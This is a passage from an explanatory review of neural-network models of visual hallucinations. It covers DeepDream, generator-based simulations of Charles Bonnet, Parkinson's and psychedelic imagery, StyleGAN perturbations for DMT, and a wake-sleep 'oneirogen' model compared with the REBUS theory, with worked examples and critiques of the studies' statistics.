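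The program could work without the backward pass. It could brighten one pixel slightly, run the classifier forwards, record the change in L, and repeat this for every pixel. In the two-pixel example, brightening the left pixel by 0.001 raises L from 0.0008 to 0.0008405, a slope of 0.0405, which is close to the exact gradient of 0.04. For a colour frame of the Sussex film, this method would be too slow to use because each update would need about 25 million forward passes, but it would produce almost the same film. Backpropagation is therefore a fast way to calculate the change, and the classifier doesn't need feedback for the images to appear.

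If the classifier and the program are treated as a single system, that system is recurrent, because its output affects its next input. But this loop runs through the outside world, so it doesn't supply the feedback that recurrent processing theory requires. An artist who keeps retouching a painting to bring out a face they noticed in it is in a similar loop. The artist's brain contains feedback, but the loop through the canvas isn't part of it.

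Defenders of the model can accept all this and still argue that the procedure stands in for top-down influence. Suzuki and colleagues claim only a "functional (though not computational)" parallel with predictive processing. They say DeepDream imposes a strong expectation on sensory input, and the chosen layer determines whether the expectation is of edges or animals. In *Beyond the reducing valve*, Suzuki (2026) adds that pixels are only the output format and that the model does not place the experience in the eye or early visual cortex. He also argues that DeepDream differs from an ordinary visual effect because its patterns come from features the classifier learned for recognising objects, not from a designer.

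This reply justifies using DeepDream to explore how imagery might depend on the level of the visual hierarchy, but not calling the model "feedback-driven". The parallel assumes that the brain uses top-down signals, so it can't be evidence for them. The parallel is also looser than it sounds, because DeepDream amplifies a response to the evidence rather than weighing an expectation against it. The basic objective has no term that pulls the picture back towards the original, and how far the picture departs from the scene depends largely on the number and size of the updates the programmer chooses.

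The interpretation has also changed. In 2017 Suzuki and colleagues compared the DeepDream process to an excessively strong expectation. In 2026 Suzuki explained psychedelic patterns by a loosened constraint, which exposes features that a separate image generator would normally keep hidden. Pictures from the same algorithm fit both accounts, so they cannot show whether psychedelics strengthen or weaken expectations.

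### Who or what is hallucinating?

By the time the "dog" features in DeepDream's classifier respond strongly, the program has put dog-like patterns into the picture. The classifier's activity therefore matches its input, so the classifier does not hallucinate in the sense defined for models. The mismatch is between the altered picture and the original scene.

If the whole procedure models a person looking at the original scene, it mostly models illusion. When Suzuki and colleagues reused the 2017 settings in their 2024 study, a mushroom or flower turned into something like a fish or a bird but kept much of its overall shape. This resembles reports of psychedelic imagery with open eyes. The procedure cannot account for imagery with closed eyes, which has no scene to start from, unless the random noise that Mordvintsev and colleagues started from represents spontaneous brain activity.

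The volunteers in the headset saw patterns that were really on the screen and disappeared if they closed their eyes, so they were not hallucinating. Their brain activity shows how people respond to a strange film, which may be quite different from how the brain produces strange images itself. Greco and colleagues suggest that the extra gamma connections in their 2021 study reflect an overload of prediction errors caused by unpredictable input. If so, the film increased bottom-up signalling, and the result provides little evidence about the top-down influence that DeepDream is supposed to imitate.

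A DeepDream film is better suited to recording what hallucinations look like. Suzuki and colleagues proposed in 2017 that people who have hallucinated could adjust the network layer, strength and type of pattern until the film matched what they remembered. Researchers could use these settings to describe the imagery more precisely than a questionnaire can, and to check whether people who had taken the same drug chose similar layers.

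## Simulating three kinds of hallucination with a classifier and an image generator

DeepDream pictures resemble some psychedelic imagery, but not the ordinary people and animals that many patients see. In 2024 Suzuki and colleagues tried to imitate both kinds of hallucination with one system. They joined a classifier to a network that generates realistic images, then chose settings to match the hallucinations of three groups: people with Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who had taken psychedelics, and people with Parkinson's disease or Lewy body dementia. In the last two diseases, the protein alpha-synuclein builds up in brain cells, and patients often see relatives, strangers or animals that are not there.

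### Activation maximisation with and without a generator

The system uses activation maximisation, in which a program changes an image step by step so that a chosen unit in a network responds more strongly. DeepDream does this for a whole layer. If the program can change the pixels freely, the result is usually unrecognisable. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, explain that there are so many possible images that some will excite a "candle" unit without looking like a candle.

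They solved this with a generator, a network that turns a code (a list of numbers) into a picture. The program changes only the code, and the weights of both networks stay fixed. It looks for the code y that makes this quantity as large as possible:

a_h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

G(y) is the picture the generator makes from the code, a_h is the response of the chosen unit *h* to that picture, and ‖y‖ is the size of the code. λ, set at 0.005, puts a small penalty on large codes. Nguyen and colleagues also kept each number in the code within roughly the range that real photographs produce.

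A picture of two pixels shows the effect. Suppose a unit's response is 3x₁ − x₂, and the generator has learned that the second pixel is always 80% as bright as the first, so that it draws x₁ = y and x₂ = 0.8y. Both searches start from the same picture with a step size of 0.1, and the penalty is left out:

| | Pixels changed directly | Response | Only the code changed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
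| Start | 0.50, 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.50, 0.40 | 1.10 |
| After one step | 0.80, 0.30 | 2.10 | 0.72, 0.58 | 1.58 |
| At the limits of brightness | 1, 0 | 3 | 1, 0.8 | 2.20 |

The direct search produces the stronger response, but its picture is unlike anything in the training data. The search through the generator can only produce pictures that follow the learned rule. In real networks, Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how active a unit was and how recognisable its picture was.

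Their generator came from earlier work, which had trained it to reconstruct photographs from the activity they evoke in a classifier. Its pictures had to match the originals, evoke similar activity in the classifier, and be hard to tell from real photographs for another network that was learning to do so. Activity from the sixth of the classifier's eight layers gave the best pictures. Activity from lower layers gave repeated fragments, probably because each number describes only a small patch, so no number specifies whether the whole picture contains one robin or four.

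Nguyen and colleagues describe the generator as close to a generative model but not a true one, because it has no procedure for choosing codes. In the earlier bear example, it can turn a set of facts into a picture but has no prior, p(z), from which to draw the facts. It therefore needs an outside program to give it a code before it can produce an image.

### Three dimensions and the setting for each

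Suzuki and colleagues described hallucinations by their realism, their independence from visual input and their complexity. Realism, which they call veridicality, is how closely a hallucination resembles ordinary sight. They used the generator to imitate realistic hallucinations and let the program change the pixels directly to imitate less realistic ones. They controlled realism more finely through the number of steps, because the pictures became less realistic as the program ran. The pictures stopped changing much after about 200 steps with the generator, but kept changing indefinitely without it.

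A hallucination is independent of the input, or spontaneous, if it does not develop from something already in view. The setting here is the choice of units to amplify. Suppose a photograph of a bird evokes a response of 8 in the classifier's "bird" unit, 3 in "fish" and 1 in "flower". The three options divide the program's effort like this:

| Units amplified | Bird | Fish | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|
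| One fixed in advance (here, flower) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The strongest | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All active units, as in DeepDream | 67% | 25% | 8% |

With a fixed unit, the photograph does not affect what the program is set to draw. Amplifying the strongest unit reinforces what the classifier has already recognised, and Suzuki and colleagues used this option to represent ordinary sight. Amplifying all the active units can produce a mixture of things that the photograph slightly resembles.

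The complexity of the generated image depends on the target layer, as in DeepDream. The top layer has one unit for each of 1,000 categories and tends to produce objects, while the fourth layer produces textures and patterns. The choice of unit mattered less in the fourth layer because its units respond to similar simple features.

### One photograph through the loop

Suppose the program starts with a photograph of a bird, uses the generator, and has "flower" as its fixed unit. The classifier processes the photograph from the bottom layer to the top. The program ignores the strong response of the "bird" unit and calculates how each pixel would have to change for the "flower" unit to respond more. It then extends this calculation back through the generator to find how each number in the code would have to change.

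After the program adjusts the code, the generator produces a new picture, which becomes the classifier's next input. Suzuki and colleagues ran the loop 1,000 times and kept the pictures from steps 10, 50, 100 and 1,000. The final picture shows a flower unrelated to the bird. The researchers treat the original photograph as the equivalent of visual input and the final picture as the equivalent of the experience. On that reading, this combination of settings models hallucination in the strict sense, whereas DeepDream mostly models illusion.

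The loop is no more "feedback-driven" than DeepDream, since an outside program uses the backward calculation only to determine what to change. The generator works from an abstract code down to pixels, the same direction as top-down signals in the brain. But its picture enters the classifier at the bottom, and the generator sends nothing directly to the layers in between. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of top-down connections is a fundamental difference from the human visual system.

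### Settings and scores for each condition

Suzuki and colleagues chose the settings below to fit published descriptions of each kind of hallucination. The last column gives the Inception Score, a common measure of how realistic a set of generated pictures is:

| Condition | Generator | Units amplified | Target layer | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | – | – | – | 28.54 |
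| Ordinary sight | yes | strongest | top | 22.59 |
| Parkinson's and Lewy body, complex | yes | fixed | top | 19.92 |
| Charles Bonnet, complex | yes | fixed | top | 22.40 |
| Charles Bonnet, simple | yes | fixed | fourth | 6.68 |
| Psychedelic, complex | no | all active | top | 5.52 |
| Psychedelic, simple | no | all active | fourth | 3.42 |

The paper's summary table appears to swap the layers for simple and complex psychedelic imagery, so the layers given here follow the paper's methods description.

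To calculate the score, researchers pass each picture through a separate classifier. Let p_k be the probability it gives to category *k* for one picture, and q_k the average of p_k over the whole set. The standard formula is

score = exp(average over pictures of Σ_k p_k ln(p_k ÷ q_k))

The score depends on variety as well as realism. Each set contained 32 pictures, so the highest possible score, as Suzuki and colleagues note, was 32. A set scores 32 if the classifier confidently puts every picture in a different category. If the pictures are just as clear but fall into 16 categories, two in each, the score is 16. If they are all perfect flowers in a single category, the score is 1.

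The scores also depend on the settings more than they appear to. Amplifying a single category unit pushes a picture towards one clear category, which is much of what the score measures, while amplifying all active units blends categories. Suzuki and colleagues did not report scores for the other combinations, such as a fixed unit without the generator. The low scores for psychedelic imagery could therefore come from leaving out the generator, mixing categories, or both.

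The simulation of complex hallucinations in Charles Bonnet syndrome differs from the one for Parkinson's disease and Lewy body dementia only in that the researchers blurred the centre of each photograph by hand to imitate the loss of central vision. The Charles Bonnet simulation scored higher, 22.40 against 19.92, though there is no obvious reason why starting from a blurred photograph should produce a more realistic hallucination. Each set has only one score and no margin of error, so a gap this size probably means little.

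The blur is also the only part of the simulation that represents eye disease. The program would turn a sharp photograph into a flower just as readily, so lost sight does not cause the hallucination here the way lost input does in the Boltzmann machine.

### What patients chose

Schwartzman interviewed 22 patients by video or telephone to compare the pictures with real hallucinations. Nine had Parkinson's disease, three had Lewy body dementia and ten had Charles Bonnet syndrome. The patients rated the visual quality of their complex hallucinations from 1 to 10, where 10 meant identical to normal sight. Eleven of the 12 patients with Parkinson's or Lewy body dementia gave a rating of at least 5, as did nine of the ten with Charles Bonnet syndrome.

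Nearly all the patients said their hallucinations appeared independently of the scene. Two patients with Parkinson's disease reported occasional exceptions, and one had seen a pair of slippers turn into rats that ran across the bathroom floor. Nine of the ten patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome had both simple and complex hallucinations, while most of the others had only complex ones. These answers broadly agree with the descriptions Suzuki and colleagues used to choose the settings.

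The patients then looked at two grids of pictures, one made with the generator and one without. Each grid had ten columns. The first showed the unaltered photographs, and the rest showed the results after 5, 10, 50 and more steps, up to 1,000. Schwartzman asked which column, if any, looked most like their hallucinations. Seventeen patients could do the task, and all chose from the generator grid.

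For complex hallucinations, though, the ten patients with Parkinson's or Lewy body disease chose an average of only 3 steps. The lowest option above zero was 5, so at least four patients must have picked the unaltered photographs, which were the same in both grids and which neither method had produced. Their choices suggest that the hallucinations looked realistic, but they aren't evidence that the generator's pictures resembled them.

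The seven patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome chose an average of 18.6 steps, with a standard deviation of 36.1. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that these patients' hallucinations were somewhat less realistic than those of the other group. But the figures would be the same if one patient chose the 100-step column and nobody else went above 10, so this difference may be due to a single patient.

For simple hallucinations, one patient with Parkinson's disease and four with Charles Bonnet syndrome chose images altered over an average of 760 steps. This is better evidence for the generator's pictures, because the patients preferred heavily altered images to the original photographs. But it comes from only five people, and Schwartzman, a co-author of the study, presumably knew which grid was supposed to match.

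The pictures also differed from the hallucinations in content. Adults appeared in the hallucinations of 20 of the 22 patients, but the fixed units for complex imagery were "flower", "bird", "mushroom", "lamp" and "volcano". Pictures of people might not have worked well, because Nguyen and colleagues found that their method drew the faces of humans and other animals poorly. The patients could therefore judge only the general look of the pictures. Suzuki and colleagues also acknowledge that a fixed unit always produces the same kind of hallucination, which oversimplifies what patients see.

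### What people who had taken psychedelics chose

In an online survey, Suzuki and colleagues asked people to recall one experience with LSD, psilocybin or DMT from the past year. In each trial, participants saw six pictures, three made with the generator and three without, and picked the one most like their experience or skipped the trial. The researchers had planned for 200 participants but recruited 81 and analysed data from 77. Because of this shortfall, they describe the analysis as exploratory.

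Participants chose the pictures made without the generator far more often, both for complex imagery (t = 13.02) and for simple imagery (t = 12.26). The paper gives effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 3.80 and 3.75, but these do not fit the other figures. For a test of this kind, d is t divided by the square root of the number of people:

13.02 ÷ √77 = 1.48 and 12.26 ÷ √77 = 1.40

These are still very large effects, and chance is not a plausible explanation.

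The meaning of this preference is less clear. Only 38 of the 77 people said their experience had included complex hallucinations, but the analysis of complex pictures used everyone's choices. The researchers also made the survey's complex pictures by amplifying either a fixed unit or the strongest one, rather than all active units, the setting that was supposed to represent psychedelics. This choice had no significant effect on which pictures people selected, even though only the strongest unit depends on the photograph. The survey therefore supports leaving out the generator, but it provides little evidence about the setting for independence.

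People's own descriptions raise more doubt about that setting. The simulation assumes that psychedelic imagery depends on what is in view. On a scale from 1 (completely dependent) to 5 (completely independent), people rated their simple hallucinations 2.3 on average, which fits the assumption. Their complex hallucinations averaged 3.16, slightly on the independent side, but answers varied widely (standard deviation 1.50). Suzuki and colleagues suggest that complex hallucinations may become more independent at higher doses. In their data, however, ratings of independence did not rise significantly with the reported strength of the experience (correlation 0.19, p = 0.27).

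The difference in realism was much clearer. With both scales set so that higher meant more realistic, patients rated their complex hallucinations 8.3 out of 10 and psychedelic users rated theirs 3.2 (d = 2.55). Part of this gap may come from the wording, because the interview asked about visual quality and the survey asked how similar the experiences were to normal visual experiences. Someone who saw a sharp image of a dragon might give it a high rating in the interview and a low one in the survey.

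One result followed less directly from the researchers' choice of settings. People who reported stronger experiences tended to prefer pictures that had gone through more steps, with correlations of 0.33 for complex imagery and 0.31 for simple imagery. The number of steps may therefore be a rough measure of intensity, though reported intensity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in people's preferences.

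### A model of appearances, not of disease

Suzuki and colleagues call their approach computational neurophenomenology. Francisco Varela proposed neurophenomenology, in which careful first-person descriptions of experience and findings about the brain constrain each other. The computational version adds a model that reproduces particular properties of an experience, such as how realistic it looks, rather than an ability such as recognising objects.

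They state twice that they did not design the simulations to map directly onto the disease processes behind the hallucinations, which limits what the patients' and drug users' choices can support. Finding that realistic hallucinations look more like realistic pictures does not show that patients' brains contain something like the generator, or that psychedelics switch it off. The interviews and survey mainly confirmed the descriptions that had guided the choice of settings. They could have contradicted those descriptions, as the ratings of independence partly did, but most theories of hallucination are compatible with either outcome.

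In 2026 Suzuki interpreted the settings more ambitiously, proposing that the generator still works in Parkinson's disease and Lewy body dementia but produces images of the wrong category, while under psychedelics its influence weakens. A further component determines whether an image comes from outside or from within, and Suzuki links its failure to hallucinations in schizophrenia. Suzuki treats the patients' choices from 2024 as partial support, but the patients chose pictures for their appearance, and those choices could not show which component had gone wrong.

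Suzuki also proposes an experiment in which people judge whether pictures are real or generated while researchers vary the layer, the generator and the number of steps. One prediction is that pictures made with the generator will pass as real after fewer steps. This makes sense only if the sequences start from something unrealistic, such as noise, but the 2024 sequences started from photographs and became less realistic. The experiment would test how people judge pictures on a screen, and researchers would need a further step to connect those judgements to images that the brain produces itself.

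### Perturbing a face generator to imitate DMT

Other researchers have kept the generator and changed how it works. *Neural network models for DMT-induced visual hallucinations* (Schartner and Timmermann, 2020) uses StyleGAN, a network from NVIDIA that draws realistic faces of people who do not exist. A list of 512 numbers determines what a face looks like, and the network adds random noise at each of its 18 layers to supply fine details such as freckles and individual hairs.

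When Schartner and Timmermann removed the noise, the faces became smoother and looked more like paintings. They compared this with the "cleaned-up" scenes that people describe after taking DMT. Making the noise ten times as strong in all but the last four layers produced less realistic faces in a different style. Noise 40 times as strong in the first five layers left hardly any face. They considered the stronger noise less suitable as a model of DMT.

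They also used a style-transfer network, which redraws the content of one picture in the style of another. With a moderate emphasis on style, a portrait was still recognisable, as the surroundings often are at lower doses of DMT with the eyes open. With a very strong emphasis, the style covered the portrait almost completely, which they compare to a high dose. They note that, with suitable pictures, the method could illustrate nearly any reported hallucination. This makes it useful for illustration but weak as an explanation, since hardly any report could count against it.

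Schartner and Timmermann call their interpretations speculative and did not ask anyone who had taken DMT to judge the pictures. They suggest that removing the noise corresponds to blocking information from outside, which gives the brain's own signals more influence. The comparison is loose because StyleGAN's noise contains no information about the outside world. Elsewhere they compare the noise to spontaneous activity in early visual areas, which also comes from within the brain.

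Their suggestion also seems to conflict with evidence that psychedelics increase bottom-up signalling. They reply that bottom-up signals can begin inside the visual system, so early visual areas could send more signals upwards while the eyes send fewer. This is possible, but it can't be tested with the faces, because StyleGAN turns its numbers and noise into a picture in a single pass, without processing an image from the bottom up.

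StyleGAN's faces have no matching stimulus even at its normal settings, so removing the noise changes how they look but not whether they count as hallucinations. Suzuki and colleagues imitated psychedelic imagery by removing the generator, while Schartner and Timmermann kept a generator and removed its noise. Since such different changes can both produce pictures that look psychedelic, resemblance alone cannot identify what the drugs do. *Modeling the hallucinatory effects of classical psychedelics* proposes more specifically that the drug changes the balance between bottom-up and top-down signals within the network.

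## Psychedelics as a shift towards the dreaming phase of a wake-sleep network

In *Modeling the hallucinatory effects of classical psychedelics* (2026), Colin Bredenberg, Fabrice Normandin, Blake Richards and Guillaume Lajoie built networks in which they could directly change the balance between bottom-up and top-down signals. During training, the networks alternated between a "wake" phase, in which an image drives activity upwards, and a "sleep" phase, in which the network generates an image from the top down. The researchers modelled a psychedelic by mixing some of the sleep phase into the wake phase. They propose that psychedelics cause hallucinations by pushing the waking cortex part of the way into a state it normally enters during sleep. They call this the oneirogen hypothesis, after a word for substances that produce dreams.

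### Two pathways that train each other

The training method is the wake-sleep algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 1995. It requires two separate sets of connections, a recognition pathway that runs from the image up to the top layer and a generative pathway that runs back down to the image. Each pathway provides training examples for the other.

In the wake phase, the network receives a real image, and the recognition pathway sets the activity of each layer in turn. The generative connections do not affect this activity, but they learn from it to better predict each layer's activity from the layer above. In the sleep phase, the network receives no image. Instead, the top layer takes random values, and the generative pathway turns them into activity in each lower layer and finally into an image. The recognition connections then learn from this image, because the top-layer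 values that produced it are known and provide the correct interpretation, which is never available for a photograph.

Let r_i be the activity of unit *i*, h_i the value that the recognition pathway predicts for it from the layer below, and μ_i (mu) the value that the generative pathway predicts from the layer above. For a connection that carries a signal x, the rules are roughly

sleep: change in recognition weight = rate × (r_i − h_i) × x

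wake: change in generative weight = rate × (r_i − μ_i) × x

The full rules also account for the noise in each pathway and the shape of the unit's response. Suppose that during sleep the generative pathway sets a unit to 0.8, but the recognition pathway would have set it to 0.5. With a signal of 1 and a rate of 0.1, the recognition weight rises by 0.03, so the recognition pathway will set the unit to 0.53 the next time it receives the same image.

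With enough training, the signals from the two pathways match fairly well. Bredenberg and colleagues found that, in trained networks, bottom-up and top-down inputs to the same unit were much more closely correlated than inputs to two randomly chosen units. Untrained networks showed no such difference.

This network has separate weights for bottom-up and top-down signals, which is closer to the brain's anatomy than the Boltzmann machine's shared weights. However, its waking perception uses no feedback. Bredenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since top-down signals do affect waking perception. They accepted it partly because one upward pass takes far less computation than waiting for a Boltzmann machine to settle.

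It is also unknown whether the brain learns this way. *Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming* presents a rival model in which both pathways learn during wakefulness and REM sleep, the stage with the most bizarre dreams. In wake-sleep learning, each pathway learns only during wakefulness or only during sleep. Recording from the relevant parts of neurons in waking and sleeping mice could therefore distinguish between the two models.

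### Dendrites and serotonin receptors

The proposed link to the brain depends on the shape of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Their basal dendrites, the branches near the cell body, receive most of their input from lower areas and the senses. Their apical dendrites, which reach towards the surface of the cortex, receive input from higher areas. Bredenberg and colleagues treat the basal input as the recognition pathway and the apical input as the generative pathway.

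LSD, psilocybin and DMT all activate the serotonin 2A receptor, and blocking this receptor largely removes their effects on perception. The receptor is common on apical dendrites and also occurs on parvalbumin interneurons, inhibitory cells that act near the cell body. A psychedelic could therefore strengthen top-down input and weaken bottom-up input at the same time, and experiments on brain tissue give some support to both effects. During REM sleep, parvalbumin interneurons become more active, while the interneurons that inhibit apical dendrites become less active. This similarity is the main biological reason for comparing the drug state to dreaming.

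The model reduces all this to the mixing parameter α (alpha), which sets the share of top-down control over each unit and ranges from 0 in the wake phase to 1 in the sleep phase. Each neuron in a real brain would have its own value, but Bredenberg and colleagues used one value for the whole network and raised it to represent a larger dose.

### One unit between waking and sleep

A unit's activity, apart from random noise, depends on this blend of its two inputs:

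f(h, μ, α) = κ × ln[(1 − α) × exp(h ÷ κ) + α × exp(μ ÷ κ)]

The constant κ is 0.35. At α = 0 the second term disappears and the result is h, the bottom-up input. At α = 1 only μ, the top-down input, remains.

Take a unit that detects a particular pen stroke, with an input of 1 when the stroke is present and 0 when it is absent. If the image does not contain the stroke but the higher layers predict it, then h = 0 and μ = 1. At α = 0.5, exp(1 ÷ 0.35) is 17.4, half of 1 + 17.4 is 9.2, and 0.35 × ln 9.2 is 0.78. The table compares this case with a real stroke that the higher layers do not predict:

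| α | Real stroke, not predicted | Predicted stroke, not real | Predicted stroke with a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The formula gives more weight to whichever input is larger. Even at α = 0.1, a predicted stroke is a third of the way to full strength, while a real one has barely faded. Hallucinations therefore appear on top of the real image instead of replacing it. Bredenberg and colleagues chose this formula and value of κ because they had this effect, so the effect is not independent evidence that the model resembles psychedelic experience.

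In the pure wake phase, one upward pass sets all the activity, and in the pure sleep phase one downward pass does. At values in between, each layer depends on the layers above and below it at the same time, so the researchers ran the network for 800 small steps:

new activity = (1 − 1/τ) × old activity + (1/τ) × f + noise

The paper gives τ (tau) as 0.1, but the equation would then multiply each unit's previous activity by −9 at every step. Presumably 0.1 is the value of 1/τ, which would mean each unit keeps 90% of its activity from one step to the next.

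The term "feedback-driven" fits this model because top-down signals change the activity of lower units through the network's own connections, with no outside program editing the picture. At intermediate values of α, the network is also recurrent, because signals go up and down repeatedly. At α = 1, the most dream-like state, signals only go down, so there is no loop.

### Digits, ripples and faces

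The main network learned the MNIST handwritten digits with layers of only 32, 16 and 6 units, whereas the Boltzmann machine that learned the same digits had more than 3,000 hidden units. The researchers could see the smaller network's hallucinations without a separate decoder by inspecting its lowest layer, which represents the stimulus and also receives top-down input.

As α rose, the digit in this layer gradually gained strokes that were not in the image. At the highest values, the activity no longer matched the input but still had smooth strokes and roughly the form of a digit. In human perception, this would be called a shift from illusion to hallucination. Suzuki and colleagues suggested a similar progression as the dose increases, although their survey did not clearly show one.

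Bredenberg and colleagues imitated closed eyes by giving the network an entirely black image. As α rose, increasingly complex, digit-like patterns appeared. Raising α immediately reduces the black image's influence, which fits a drug's effect better than the Boltzmann machine's slow adaptation would.

A second network was trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, but it was not powerful enough to generate realistic scenes. With both photographs and black images, it produced mostly ripples. Bredenberg and colleagues compare these to the "breathing" and "rippling" surfaces that people report at low doses. The resemblance may be accidental, because the network had failed to learn what objects look like, whereas people who see rippling walls have learned this. In their reply to reviewers, they acknowledge that it is hard to judge how well such pictures match people's experiences.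 They did not ask anyone who had taken psychedelics to rate the pictures.

One reviewer asked whether the images should look more like DeepDream's. In response, the researchers added experiments with two very deep variational autoencoders, much larger networks that others had already trained. One had learned from Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 pixel photographs, and the other from photographs of faces. Both had learned through backpropagation, which is a less plausible description of learning in the brain than the wake-sleep algorithm. These networks also use top-down signals during ordinary recognition.

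Running them for hundreds of steps would have taken too much computing, so the researchers used one upward and one downward pass, with a plain average:

activity = (1 − α) × recognition sample + α × generative sample

They raised α only in the top 35 layers, to encourage more abstract hallucinations. The photograph network produced textures and geometric shapes, and the face network produced increasingly bizarre features. Both also generated content from a black image. In the photograph network, fine details changed at low values of α, and the overall layout changed only at higher values.

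These pictures are richer, but even the large photograph network did not produce the people, animals and complete scenes that psychedelic users sometimes report. The face network produced faces because it had learned only faces.

### Which results need top-down signals?

For comparison, Bredenberg and colleagues raised α in an untrained network. They also made the activity of units in a trained network noisier while leaving its bottom-up input unchanged. Both controls produced something like television static instead of digit-like shapes. Structured hallucinations therefore depended on learned top-down connections, and disturbing a trained network was not enough to produce them.

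The noise control is also useful for judging the model's other results:

| Measure | Trained network as α rises | Trained network as noise rises |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the lowest layer | digit-like shapes | static |
| Variability with a fixed image | rises | rises |
| Change in connection weights | rises, then falls | rises |
| Number of independent patterns of activity | about the same | rises |
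| Effect of silencing the top layer | grows | none |

Variability rises because the image has less influence on the network's activity. For example, if a tenth of the images are 7s, a unit that is on for every 7 and off for every other digit has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 across the whole set. In the wake phase, all of this variance comes from differences between images, since the unit always responds the same way to the same image. In the sleep phase, the network generates a 7 about a tenth of the time whatever the image, so the unit's activity varies just as much when the image is fixed. As expected, a classifier that identified digits from the network's activity became less accurate as α rose.

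This example also explains why correlations between units stayed largely the same. Two units that detect different parts of a 7 are on together both when the network receives an image of a 7 and when it generates one. Over many images, a well-trained network has similar patterns of activity in both phases. In untrained networks, raising α changed the correlations a great deal. Bredenberg and colleagues cite a study in which people who did a task under psilocybin also showed only small changes in the connections between brain areas.

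Many experiments have found that psychedelics increase plasticity, the capacity of connections between neurons to change. To measure this in the model, the researchers calculated how much the weights would change over 512 test images. The change was greatest at about α = 0.5. In a trained network in its normal state, the corrections for different images largely cancel out, but hallucinatory activity disrupts this cancellation. The changes also pointed in increasingly different directions from those of ordinary learning, so Bredenberg and colleagues compare them to noise rather than useful learning. They suggest this noise might help someone whose brain is stuck in an unhelpful state, but it could equally do harm. Since added noise increased plasticity too, this result provides little support for the top-down explanation.

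Finally, the researchers silenced either the top layer or the top-down input to the lowest layer. Both interventions reduced variability in the lowest layer, more so at higher α. This follows almost directly from the model's definition, because at α = 0 the higher layers have no influence on the lowest one. The result is more useful as a prediction, since nobody has done the equivalent experiment in animals.

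### REBUS and the opposite use of the same receptor

In *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain*, Carhart-Harris and Friston (2019) propose almost the reverse. REBUS stands for "relaxed beliefs under psychedelics", where "beliefs" include any expectation the brain uses to interpret its input. The theory builds on predictive coding, in which higher brain areas send predictions down and lower areas send back prediction errors, the part of the input that the predictions missed.

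According to REBUS, psychedelics activate serotonin 2A receptors on deep-layer pyramidal neurons, which are thought to represent expectations. This makes the expectations less precise and more sensitive to prediction errors from lower brain areas. Information that strong expectations normally suppress can then reach higher areas and enter awareness. At low doses this mostly affects vision, while at high doses it can weaken beliefs about oneself, including the sense of being a separate person.

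The two theories therefore start from the same receptor on the same kind of cell but reach opposite conclusions about top-down influence. In the lamppost example, the expectation had a weight of 20% and the combined estimate was 28 metres. If the drug lowers that weight to 10%, as REBUS would suggest, the combined estimate moves to 29 metres, closer to the visual estimate of 30. If the drug raises the weight to 50%, as the oneirogen hypothesis would suggest, the combined estimate moves to 25 metres, closer to the expected 20.

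This calculation alone implies that relaxing expectations should make people see what is in front of them more accurately. REBUS therefore needs another source of imagery, and Carhart-Harris and Friston say that the released information can come from within the brain as well as from the senses. This makes closed-eye visions possible but doesn't specify what they will look like. Bredenberg and colleagues know of no study that has directly analysed the hallucinations such a mechanism would produce.

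The main network cannot be used for the comparison either, because its top-down influence is already zero when it is awake, so there are no expectations to relax. The large autoencoders do use top-down signals in ordinary recognition, but the experiments only strengthened the generative side. Weakening it in the same networks would show whether that also produces hallucinations.

### Predictions that could separate the theories

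Bredenberg and colleagues list five predictions and compare the oneirogen hypothesis with REBUS, Ermentrout and Cowan's model of patterns in the cortex, and DeepDream:

| Under a psychedelic | Oneirogen | Ermentrout and Cowan | REBUS | DeepDream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons vary more in response to the same stimulus | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Correlations between neurons across many stimuli stay the same | yes | no | no | no |
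| Silencing apical dendrites reduces variability more than usual | yes | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction |
| Silencing higher areas affects lower ones more than usual | yes | no | no | yes |
| The drug acts through the circuits that replay activity in sleep | yes | no | no | no |

Greater variability cannot distinguish the oneirogen hypothesis from REBUS, although researchers have often cited it as evidence for REBUS. Silencing higher areas is the most useful test of the dispute over top-down influence, because the two theories predict opposite results. Dense connections would complicate this experiment in the brain, because they make higher and lower areas much harder to separate than the numbered layers of a network.

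Some entries are debatable. DeepDream's classifier is purely feedforward, so its "yes" for silencing higher areas holds only if the program's changes to the picture count as top-down influence. Bredenberg and colleagues judged REBUS a "no" on correlations without simulating the theory.

*5-MeO-DMT induces sleep-like LFP spectral signatures in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports that a psychedelic related to DMT gave awake rats brain rhythms resembling those of sleep. However, similar rhythms can come from different circuits, and this drug also acts strongly on the serotonin 1A receptor. During slow-wave sleep, the hippocampus, which is important for memory, replays recent activity together with the cortex. But Bredenberg and colleagues note that an experiment with LSD in animals did not find stronger coupling between the two, so they consider REM sleep the better comparison.

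### Conflicting evidence from people

Studies of how waves of activity travel across the cortex support REBUS. According to *Stroboscopic light stimulation as a controllable probe of the psilocybin state*, people resting with their eyes closed normally have alpha waves that travel from higher areas to lower ones. DMT greatly reduced these waves and strengthened waves in the opposite direction. Bredenberg and colleagues reply that a wave's direction does not prove which area caused it, and that DMT may act especially strongly in the visual cortex. They also suggest that local connections there could start a wave without input from the eyes, much as in Ermentrout and Cowan's model. This last explanation is plausible, but accepting it means conceding that some of the imagery might not start in higher areas.

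By contrast, the psilocybin study by Stoliker and colleagues is consistent with a higher α, which represents weaker responses to input and stronger top-down influence. They inferred that higher visual areas inhibited early ones less and that both became less sensitive to the signals they received. They linked this reduced sensitivity to closed-eye imagery. However, they inferred these changes from a statistical model of slow changes in blood oxygen and did not measure them directly.

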